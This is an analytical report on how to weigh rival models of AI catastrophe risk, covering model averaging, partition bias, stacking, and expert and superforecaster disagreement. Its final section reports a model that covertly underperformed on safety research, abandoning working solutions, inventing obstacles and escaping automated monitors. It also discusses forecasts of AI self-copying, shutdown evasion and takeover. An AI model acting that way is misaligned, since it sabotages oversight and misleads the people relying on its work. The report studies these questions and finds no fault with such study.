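A more serious difficulty is how to measure the distance between models. One of George's suggestions is to compare the probabilities that two models assign to the data. Suppose the analyst adds a third model, Late, which makes the same predictions as Low about everything observable before a catastrophe but puts the risk at 20%. If distance is measured by these predictions, Low and Late count as the same model and share a weight of 1/2, so the averaged risk is 15.25%. The averaged risk falls to 10.5% if distance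 is measured by forecasts of catastrophe, because Late then shares its weight with High instead. Both measures are reasonable, and the data cannot be used to choose between them.

Economists have given equal weight to theories of growth instead of to regressions, according to the review *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). This requires someone to decide what counts as one theory. The review also describes a comparison of equal weights with two dilution-style priors. All three predicted about equally well, so predictive success was little help in choosing among them, even though they gave very different probabilities that particular variables belonged in the model.

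### How a list shifts people's probabilities

How a list divides the possibilities also affects people who believe they are using their own judgement. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*) found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over whatever events the questioner lists. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

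In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23% when it suggested several candidates. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated this and three related studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the scenarios, but it was weaker than in the original, and they did not find it consistently when people chose between bets. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the bias also shifts people's lower and upper limits when they give a range instead of a single probability.

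Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the person's real support for an event and an equal share for each event listed. Suppose the mixture is half and half, and an expert's real support for High is 0.5. If the list is Low and High, the expert gives High 0.5. If the list is Low and the three High variants, the expert gives the variants a total of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Clemen and Ulu hope to use such models to correct the bias, but the correction requires an estimate of the mixture's proportions, which will vary with how much the expert knows.

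### Indifference in a model of AI risk

The same rule can operate inside a single model. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (T), or people might ban the research (C). Failing that, extremely powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment, A), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight, O). Humanity is destroyed (D) only if all four fail:

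$$P(D) = P(\neg T)\, P(\neg C \mid \neg T)\, P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C)\, P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A)$$

If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk rises to 66% if each chance is 10% and falls to 0.01% if each is 90%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no opinion about any safeguard should put the risk above 6.25%. The best way to oversee AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into one kind that relies on aligned AI and one that doesn't, and divides oversight's 50% chance of working equally between them. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so oversight's chance falls to 25% and the risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. This is a rise of 50%, not the 33% that Grossi states.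 Adding a third kind of oversight, which relies on a ban, brings the risk to 10.4%.

These numbers are inconsistent. In futures with extremely powerful AI, alignment has a 50% chance. On Grossi's assumptions, oversight by aligned AI works whenever alignment succeeds and never when it fails, so it must also have a 50% chance in those futures, but the split gives it 25%. Correcting this figure to 50% and keeping the even split implies that one kind of oversight or the other always works, which makes the risk zero. If 50% is instead the total for both kinds, oversight never works when alignment fails, and the risk is 12.5%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define oversight's chance as the chance that it works after alignment has failed. An analyst who is indifferent about that gives it 50%, and the risk stays at 6.25%.

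Grossi may well be right that oversight is less likely to work if alignment has failed. But that is a judgement about how people will control AI, and it can't be derived from the principle of indifference.

Grossi's other argument is sounder. The four stories may not be the only ways to survive, so an analyst might add a fifth safeguard for "other survival stories". Giving it a 50% chance of working halves the risk to 3.1%. If it instead covers four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for giving the extra safeguard a probability, or even a range of probabilities.

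The philosopher Leonard Dung adds that a catch-all story doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung recommends also estimating the risk from a list of ways AI could destroy humanity. Missing survival stories make the first estimate too high and missing destruction stories make the second too low, so the true risk should lie between them. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong. Indifference fails this test, because four destruction stories, each with a 50% chance if the earlier ones haven't happened, give a lower limit of 93.75%, far above the upper limit of 6.25%.

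In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's suggestion of a fifth story, in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. They agree that their method in principle gives an upper limit on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much, because they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive. They also describe the four stories as one proposed way of dividing up the future, useful but not uniquely correct. This defence of the list is reasonable, but it relies on their knowledge of the subject, so giving each story a 50% chance is not a neutral starting point.

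### Penalties for complexity

Another family of rules gives simpler models more weight. A flexible model can fit almost any data, and if there are enough complicated models on a list, one of them will fit well by luck. The economics review describes a prior of the form

$$p(M) \propto e^{-ak}$$

where k measures the model's complexity, for example by its number of parameters, and a is a positive constant. With a = 1, five extra parameters reduce a model's prior odds by a factor of about 150. With a = 2, the factor is about 22,000. The analyst has to choose a.

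Equal prior weights don't avoid this choice. Dellaportas and colleagues show that, in large samples, a model's prior weight, the width of its within-model prior and the sample size combine into a single penalty on complexity. An analyst who adds a simplicity rule to a vague prior may therefore be penalising the same parameters twice. Prior weights that offset the width, as described earlier, still leave the part of the penalty that grows with the sample size.

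Recent priors of this kind also correct for the number of explanations a researcher has tried. Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez (2026), in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework*, build one by analogy with the Holm procedure, which makes significance tests stricter when a researcher runs many at once. Their prior behaves much like the existing "Matryoshka doll" prior. This agreement is encouraging for regressions, where the number of candidate variables is known. Such a correction is hard to apply to catastrophe models, because nobody keeps a list of the models that researchers considered and dropped.

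Most accounts of AI catastrophe are also written in prose, with no parameters to count. Penalising them for their number of premises instead could count the same doubts twice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), for example, breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives a probability for each, and multiplying these probabilities already lowers the estimate with every premise. The claim that people will keep AI under control looks simpler, but mainly because it leaves out how they will do it.

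### Weights from experts

If no formula can replace knowledge of the subject, the analyst can ask experts. In the study of fractured rock in Arizona, for example, weights informed by analysts' opinions gave better predictions than equal weights. The analyst still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

Carlsmith puts the overall chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, and describes the probabilities assigned to the premises as provisional and unstable. Carlsmith also warns that the people consulted most, friends and colleagues, are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about the issue. A panel of critics of AI risk would be skewed the other way. Someone has to decide the mix of panellists, and that decision determines much of the weighting.

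Asking many more people doesn't remove the second decision. In a large survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. An analyst averaging Low and High would need a weight of 0.80 on High to match the mean, but only 0.21 to match the median. The weights differ because very high estimates raise the mean much more than the median, and the survey can't show how much influence those estimates should have.

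An analyst could favour experts who do well on test questions with known answers, which is a good way to find people who are careful with probabilities. But the questions have to concern something other than an AI catastrophe, so the analyst must judge how far skill at answering them carries over to that subject.

### Many forecasters, few independent sources

Averaging many opinions reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose each of k forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is

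$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, while the first stays the same. The k forecasts carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand forecasts carry about as much information as two independent ones.

In an extreme case, Kauk (2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) put the researchers' survey question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The mean answer was 10.2% and the median 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers.

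If the 241 answers had independent errors, the standard error of their mean would be only 0.3 percentage points. But a shared error doesn't make the answers differ from one another, so the narrow spread shows only the part that isn't shared. This table gives the rough standard error of the mean for several correlations that would all produce the observed spread:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent forecasts | Standard error of the mean (percentage points) |
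|---|---|---|
| 0 | 241 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 13.8 |

We can't tell from the answers which row applies, but there are good reasons to expect a high correlation. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, probably including published surveys of experts. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Newer models' estimates also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5 for older models, though their average was no higher.

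The models' estimates rose with price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which suggests that the models do more than repeat a published figure. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk considers it possible that capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities. The study does not show this, and differences in training could explain the trend equally well.

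Pooling the language models with the 1,321 researchers, with equal weight for each model and researcher, would lower the mean from 16.2% to 15.3%. If the models' answers derive from what researchers have already written, that change comes from counting some opinions twice. Human experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues have the same problem to a lesser degree. Correcting for it requires an estimate of ρ, which is also a judgement because there are no past catastrophes to compare the forecasts against.

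### Stacking: weights from predictive success

*Stacking* comes closest to removing prior weights altogether. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights that make the combined predictions as good as possible. Let $q_{ik}$ be the probability that model k gives to observation i when that observation is the missing one. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the analyst picks the weights that maximise

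$$S(w) = \log\left(w_1 q_{11} + \dots + w_K q_{1K}\right) + \dots + \log\left(w_1 q_{n1} + \dots + w_K q_{nK}\right)$$

with one term for each of the n observations. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The formula contains no prior weights. Vague within-model priors also do much less harm, because each model learns from the other observations before it has to predict the missing one. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) points out that duplicating a model makes no difference either, since a copy adds no new combination of predictions. In the simulation with extra copies of one bell curve, the stacked predictions stayed the same.

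Stacking is most useful when every model on the list is wrong. Suppose an event happened in 30 of the past 100 years. One model puts the yearly rate at 10% and the other at 50%. The Bayes factor is about 1,260 in favour of the second, so with equal prior weights the Bayesian average puts nearly all its weight on that model and forecasts a rate of almost exactly 50%. Stacking chooses the mixture of models that predicts best, which can be much closer to the truth than either model alone. Here it gives each model a weight of one half and forecasts 30%.

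Yao and colleagues also found that stacking predicted better than Bayesian model averaging in a harder simulation, where 15 variables affected the outcome but each model included only one. This held in both small and large samples. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) recommends stacking for the social sciences, where it is rarely safe to assume that the list contains the true model. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) cites evidence that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian averaging. It adds that weights which don't have to sum to 1 may predict even better, and that analysts can replace the logarithm with other measures of success. These options leave some room for judgement, though far less than a free choice of prior weights.

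Stacking needs plenty of data. Yao and colleagues report that the weights become unstable in very small samples, and that their method of estimating predictive accuracy works poorly with fewer than about five observations per parameter. The invented AI accident shows how unstable the weights can be. Low gave the accident a probability of 0.2 and High gave it 0.6, so stacking on that one event puts all the weight on High, and the catastrophe estimate is 20%. If the accident hadn't happened, stacking would have put all the weight on Low, for an estimate of 1%. The Bayesian average with equal prior weights is 15.25% with the accident and 7.3% without it.

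Stacking the models on their predictions of the catastrophe itself is even less informative. Every year observed so far has passed without one, and Low gives each such year a slightly higher probability than High does. After a single year, stacking would put all the weight on Low. Bayesian updating would barely change the weights. If High's 20% risk is spread evenly over the century, the Bayes factor from that year is only about 1.002, and a prior weight of 0.5 on Low would rise to 0.5005. The stacking weights look decisive because the held-out cases include no catastrophes, so stacking never penalises a model for underestimating the risk.

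The analyst could stack on observed events, such as AI accidents or advances in capability, so that the weights measure how well each model predicts those events. If two models predict them equally well but disagree about catastrophe, every set of weights gets the same score, and the score gives no reason to prefer any estimate between the two models' forecasts over another. Bayesian averaging would at least return the prior weights, which the analyst stated openly.

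How well a model predicts other kinds of event is a poor basis for weighting its forecast of AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the comparisons forecasters have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and argues that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong for accidents, which show how organisations handle dangerous technology, but a model's success in predicting accidents is only weak evidence about its forecast for superintelligent AI. Evidence from AI systems themselves is more relevant, though *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cautions that laboratory observations are unlikely to settle how a system will behave in other environments.

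### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Forecasts combined using estimated weights are often less accurate than a plain average of the same forecasts, even when there are many past cases from which to estimate the weights. Economists have found this repeatedly when combining forecasts of growth, inflation and similar quantities, and they call it the *forecast combination puzzle*.

Much of the explanation is that estimating weights introduces errors of its own. If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the first is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. An analyst who estimates the weight from past errors does worse than equal weights if the estimate misses 0.6 by more than 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, the analyst needs about 23 past forecasts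 to bring the typical miss down to 0.1. If the variances are 1 and 1.1, equal weights are closer to ideal, and the analyst needs about 440 past forecasts to bring the typical miss down to that of equal weights.

Estimating the weights is even riskier when the forecasts' errors are correlated, because a small mistake about the correlation can lead to a large mistake in the weights. In the first example, the best weight on the better forecast is 0.96 if the correlation is 0.8, but 1.35 if it is 0.9, which means giving the other forecast a negative weight.

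This argument for the plain average assumes that the forecasts are unbiased and similarly accurate. Economists can check that assumption against decades of results, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can't. The lack of past catastrophes from which to estimate weights is therefore not enough to justify a plain average. If one of Low and High is nearly right and the other is badly wrong, their average will be less accurate than the better forecast. A plain average also depends on how the analyst counts the models, just as equal prior weights do.

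## Has any evidence separated the rival accounts of AI catastrophe?

Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe have also predicted nearer events, some of which have now happened. So far, the more worried forecasters have been more accurate about how fast AI would improve. These results are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would destroy humanity, which is what the forecasters mostly disagree about.

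### Two starting points

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eleven as concerned and eleven as sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events up to a couple of years ahead, and the other two were experts.

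They argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. They argued that AI would have to become extremely capable, acquire a reason to kill people, escape control and then reach every remote settlement, all by 2100. Any of these steps could fail or take longer than expected, and people would probably notice the danger and respond. The sceptics still saw some risk from AI, and one of them called a 1% risk high.

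The concerned participants began with what more capable species have done to less capable ones. The arrival of humans, for example, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. On this account, an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Nobody yet knows how to give such an AI goals that reliably protect people, but competition pushes companies to build it anyway.

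Both arguments rely on past cases, none of which involves advanced AI. The mammals had no part in designing humans, whereas people design AI. The superforecaster David Mathers calls the comparison with earlier conquests quite weak for this reason, but still finds it more persuasive than longer arguments for concern. He was commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study.

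The groups also broke the problem down differently. The sceptics thought many things had to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group thought many things had to go right for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps tends to give a low risk of extinction in the first case and a high risk in the second, much like the lists of destruction and survival stories in the previous section.

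Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts on the sceptical side, suggests in the same comments that this difference may come from what each group predicts rather than from temperament. People who predict a break with the past have to explain how it would happen, while those who predict continuity can point to the historical record.

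### What each group expected to see first

The participants estimated the chances of 37 nearer events, all but one with a deadline around 2030, and completed a survey about the longer term. If we treat each group's median as the prediction of a single model, we can calculate how far each event would shift the weights on the two accounts. In the table, "C" marks a Bayes factor favouring the concerned account and "S" one favouring the sceptical account.

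| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Sceptics | Concerned | Bayes factor if it happens | Bayes factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 25 C | 1.3 S |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 2% | 43% | 22 C | 1.7 S |
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | 8 C | 4.5 S |
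| A leading model shows that it can deceive experts over a sustained period | 5% | 15% | 3 C | 1.1 S |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 2 S | 1.1 C |
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 70% | 65% | 1.1 S | 1.2 C |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains (by 2100) | 90% | 88% | 1.0 | 1.2 C |
| Most people who have studied the question agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |

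The predictions are nearly the same in the last three rows, so no outcome of those events could change the weights much. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking this century, but they disagreed about what would follow.

The mathematics row favours the sceptics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, so the answer to that row's question is almost certainly yes. But participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these forecasts, and a factor of 2 between the two medians is not much evidence for either account.

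A large Bayes factor helps separate the accounts only if the event is more probable under one of them because of what that account implies about dangerous AI. The largest factor in the last column is 4.5 in favour of the sceptics, if the US government doesn't require testing by 2030. Yet the median member of each group gave the same risk of catastrophe with or without such a rule, so the outcome would mainly show which group had better understood American politics.

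No single answer on the list would have brought the groups close together. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen to 1.3% at most, after two separate incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median concerned participant's estimate would have fallen to 2% at the lowest, after a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment. The researchers did not ask about several surprises at once, which might move participants further.

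Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 thought annual economic growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some participants took rapid growth as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Savage's argument that prior weights eventually stop mattering requires people to agree on what each model predicts, but here people disagreed even within the same group.

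### Eight weeks of discussion

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating with the other group, online and in one-to-one calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

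Events outside the discussion caused much of this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But Alex Lawsen, who took part, points out in the comments that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's leading point, that survival requires many things to go right.

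Lawsen also warns against reading too much into the sceptics' resistance, because the institute had recruited people who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. Their failure to change their minds is weaker evidence about the arguments than the same failure among randomly chosen superforecasters would be. Sanders replies that the sceptics could still have raised their estimates by a few points if the debate had exposed flaws in their reasoning. That seems right, but their resistance is evidence about how persuasive the arguments were in 2023, and nobody in the study observed anything new about how a highly capable AI behaves.

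The narrow definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the gap too. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, estimates that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover, since AI systems could seize control while the economy grew and many people survived. But the groups also disagreed widely about a broader outcome. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

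### How one question came to be worth 5%

The researchers and participants proposed about 250 ideas for questions that might bring the groups' views closer by 2030. The best question, in the first row of the table, was whether METR or a group with similar aims would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

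They illustrate the calculation with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. To average these two figures, the researchers need a single probability of yes, which they get from the geometric mean of the two people's odds:

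$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{0.315}{0.685}} \approx 0.285$$

Odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, 4.6% smaller than the present gap.

The published figures, 21.48 points and 5.35%, differ slightly because the researchers measure disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of percentage points. Adding the divergences in both directions gives 1.135 now, 1.603 after a yes and 0.923 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 1.074, a reduction of 5.3% from the current value. The 21.48 points appear to come from taking 5.35% off the original 22.7.

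Under Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap would not shrink at all, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate already equals the average of the estimates that the possible answers would lead to. For Yael, that average is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the starting figure. The expected gap shrinks by 5% only because the calculation uses a lower chance of yes than Yael does. With Blake's 15% chance of yes, it would shrink by about 8%. The 5% is therefore a compromise between their opinions about the answer, and it depends partly on assuming that Yael is too worried.

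By the same arithmetic, a question can be expected to increase disagreement. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to about 34% if they didn't. The estimate of Claire, a sceptic, was one in a billion and would not change either way. Claire also thought a yes very unlikely, so the calculation gives most of the weight to a no, which would move Riley further from Claire, and the expected disagreement grows by about 10%. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was about whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

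The METR question is more useful to someone averaging the two accounts than 5% suggests. The median probability of a yes was 1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned group. With these medians, a yes would raise a weight of 0.5 on the concerned account to 0.96, and a no would lower it to 0.43. A yes would move the sceptics much less, raising their median estimate of the risk to only 1%. They would regard AI as more dangerous than before without accepting the concerned account.

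The question remains open until the end of 2030, but recent evidence suggests that the answer so far is no. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR probably would not have reached that judgement if it thought the models could survive on their own outside the laboratory. If the final answer is no, it will favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.3.

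### The 2022 tournament and its scores

The sceptics had come from a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully sifting evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when nobody will score their forecasts for decades. As support, they note that the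 strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

Careful Bayesians could also have failed to converge if their accounts of AI made similar near-term predictions and differed only about the distant future. That would explain the combination of extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones just as well as bias does. The misjudgement of other people's opinions is better evidence of bias, because different prior weights on accounts of AI don't explain it.

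By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero.

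This result makes it hard to justify weighting the two accounts by their holders' track records. But it doesn't show that short-run skill is irrelevant, because the test was fairly weak. With at most 169 people, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more would be distinguishable from chance. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy, and many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. People with very different views of AI will often give similar answers to such questions.

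Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The no-change rule's success gives some support to the sceptics' starting point, at least over two or three years and across a mixture of subjects. But on AI, things changed faster than either group expected.

### What a factor of 65 is worth

Four of the scored questions were about how well AI would perform on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected that in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

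| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the Bayes factor would be the product of the ratios, about 65 in favour of the experts' account. Starting from equal weights, that would give it a posterior weight of 0.985. This appears to be much stronger evidence than anything from the 2023 discussions.

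But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. A forecaster who had learned that AI did unexpectedly well on MATH would have raised the probability of a high score on MMLU too. At the other extreme, suppose both groups were certain that if AI won gold by July 2025, it would also reach the other three scores. The probability of all four results would then be the probability of the gold medal alone, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the Bayes factor would be 3.7. The right figure is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

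The four questions are also only a selection from the 38, and on clean energy the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the median expert by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in technology, and AI happened to be a field where progress was fast.

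A comparison of more recent forecasts nevertheless agrees with the AI results. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The experts therefore seem to have had a better idea of how fast AI would improve.

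Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to the 2023 study's final median estimates of the risk of catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, which average about 10%. Multiplying the concerned group's weight by the factor of 65 would raise the average to 19.7%. But this treats the test scores as evidence for everything that group believes, and someone can be wrong about test scores and still be right that killing every human is difficult.

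Little of the disagreement in the 2023 survey was about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If the sceptics had been certain that such AI was coming, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12% divided by 0.90). The same calculation raises the concerned group's estimate from 20% to about 23%. These figures are rough, since they combine medians from separate questions.

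Speed could matter more through timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The survey also asked about a broad set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
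| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Over the whole thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%. If AI is developing faster than the sceptics assumed, some of the risk they placed in later centuries should be moved to this one. This is the best argument for counting the test results as evidence about catastrophe, though it applies more clearly to this wider set of outcomes than to extinction.

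The participants saw little connection between AI solving novel mathematics problems by 2030 and the risk of existential catastrophe. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such problems by then and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if AI solved them, putting the risk at 20% rather than about 24%. A sceptic whose low estimate depends mainly on expecting slow progress should probably raise it by more than the median sceptic did.

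The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he does, it would be another strong result for the experts on the speed of AI progress, but it would be difficult to apply to catastrophe for the same reason as before.

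### Model behaviour in 2026

The sceptics in the 2023 study said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Evidence about how AI systems behave is therefore more relevant than test scores, and two reports from late 2026 provide such evidence.

In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the risk was probably low. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

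A finding of low risk in mid-2026 was probable under both accounts, because even the concerned account is mainly about systems much more capable than today's. Weak evaluation methods make the finding even less informative. To take invented figures, suppose a company's report is reassuring 95% of the time if its models are safe and 80% of the time if they are seriously misaligned. A reassuring report then has a Bayes factor of about 1.2 in favour of safety. If better methods cut the 80% to 20%, the factor would be 4.75.

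METR's reason for its judgement is more informative. It attributed the low risk mainly to limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. This is mild evidence against the sceptics who expected developers to put good guardrails in place, but it supports those who expected dangerous capabilities to take a long time.

The other report, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The company's automated monitors mostly missed this behaviour. An earlier model showed essentially no gap, and GPT-6 Astra's gap grew during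 reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour.

The concerned group feared roughly this: hidden underperformance that emerges in training and escapes the monitors. Such underperformance also counts against the sceptic Dean's argument that systems below superhuman level cannot deceive people well and that people will detect the attempt. Staff did eventually notice the underperformance, so Dean was partly right.

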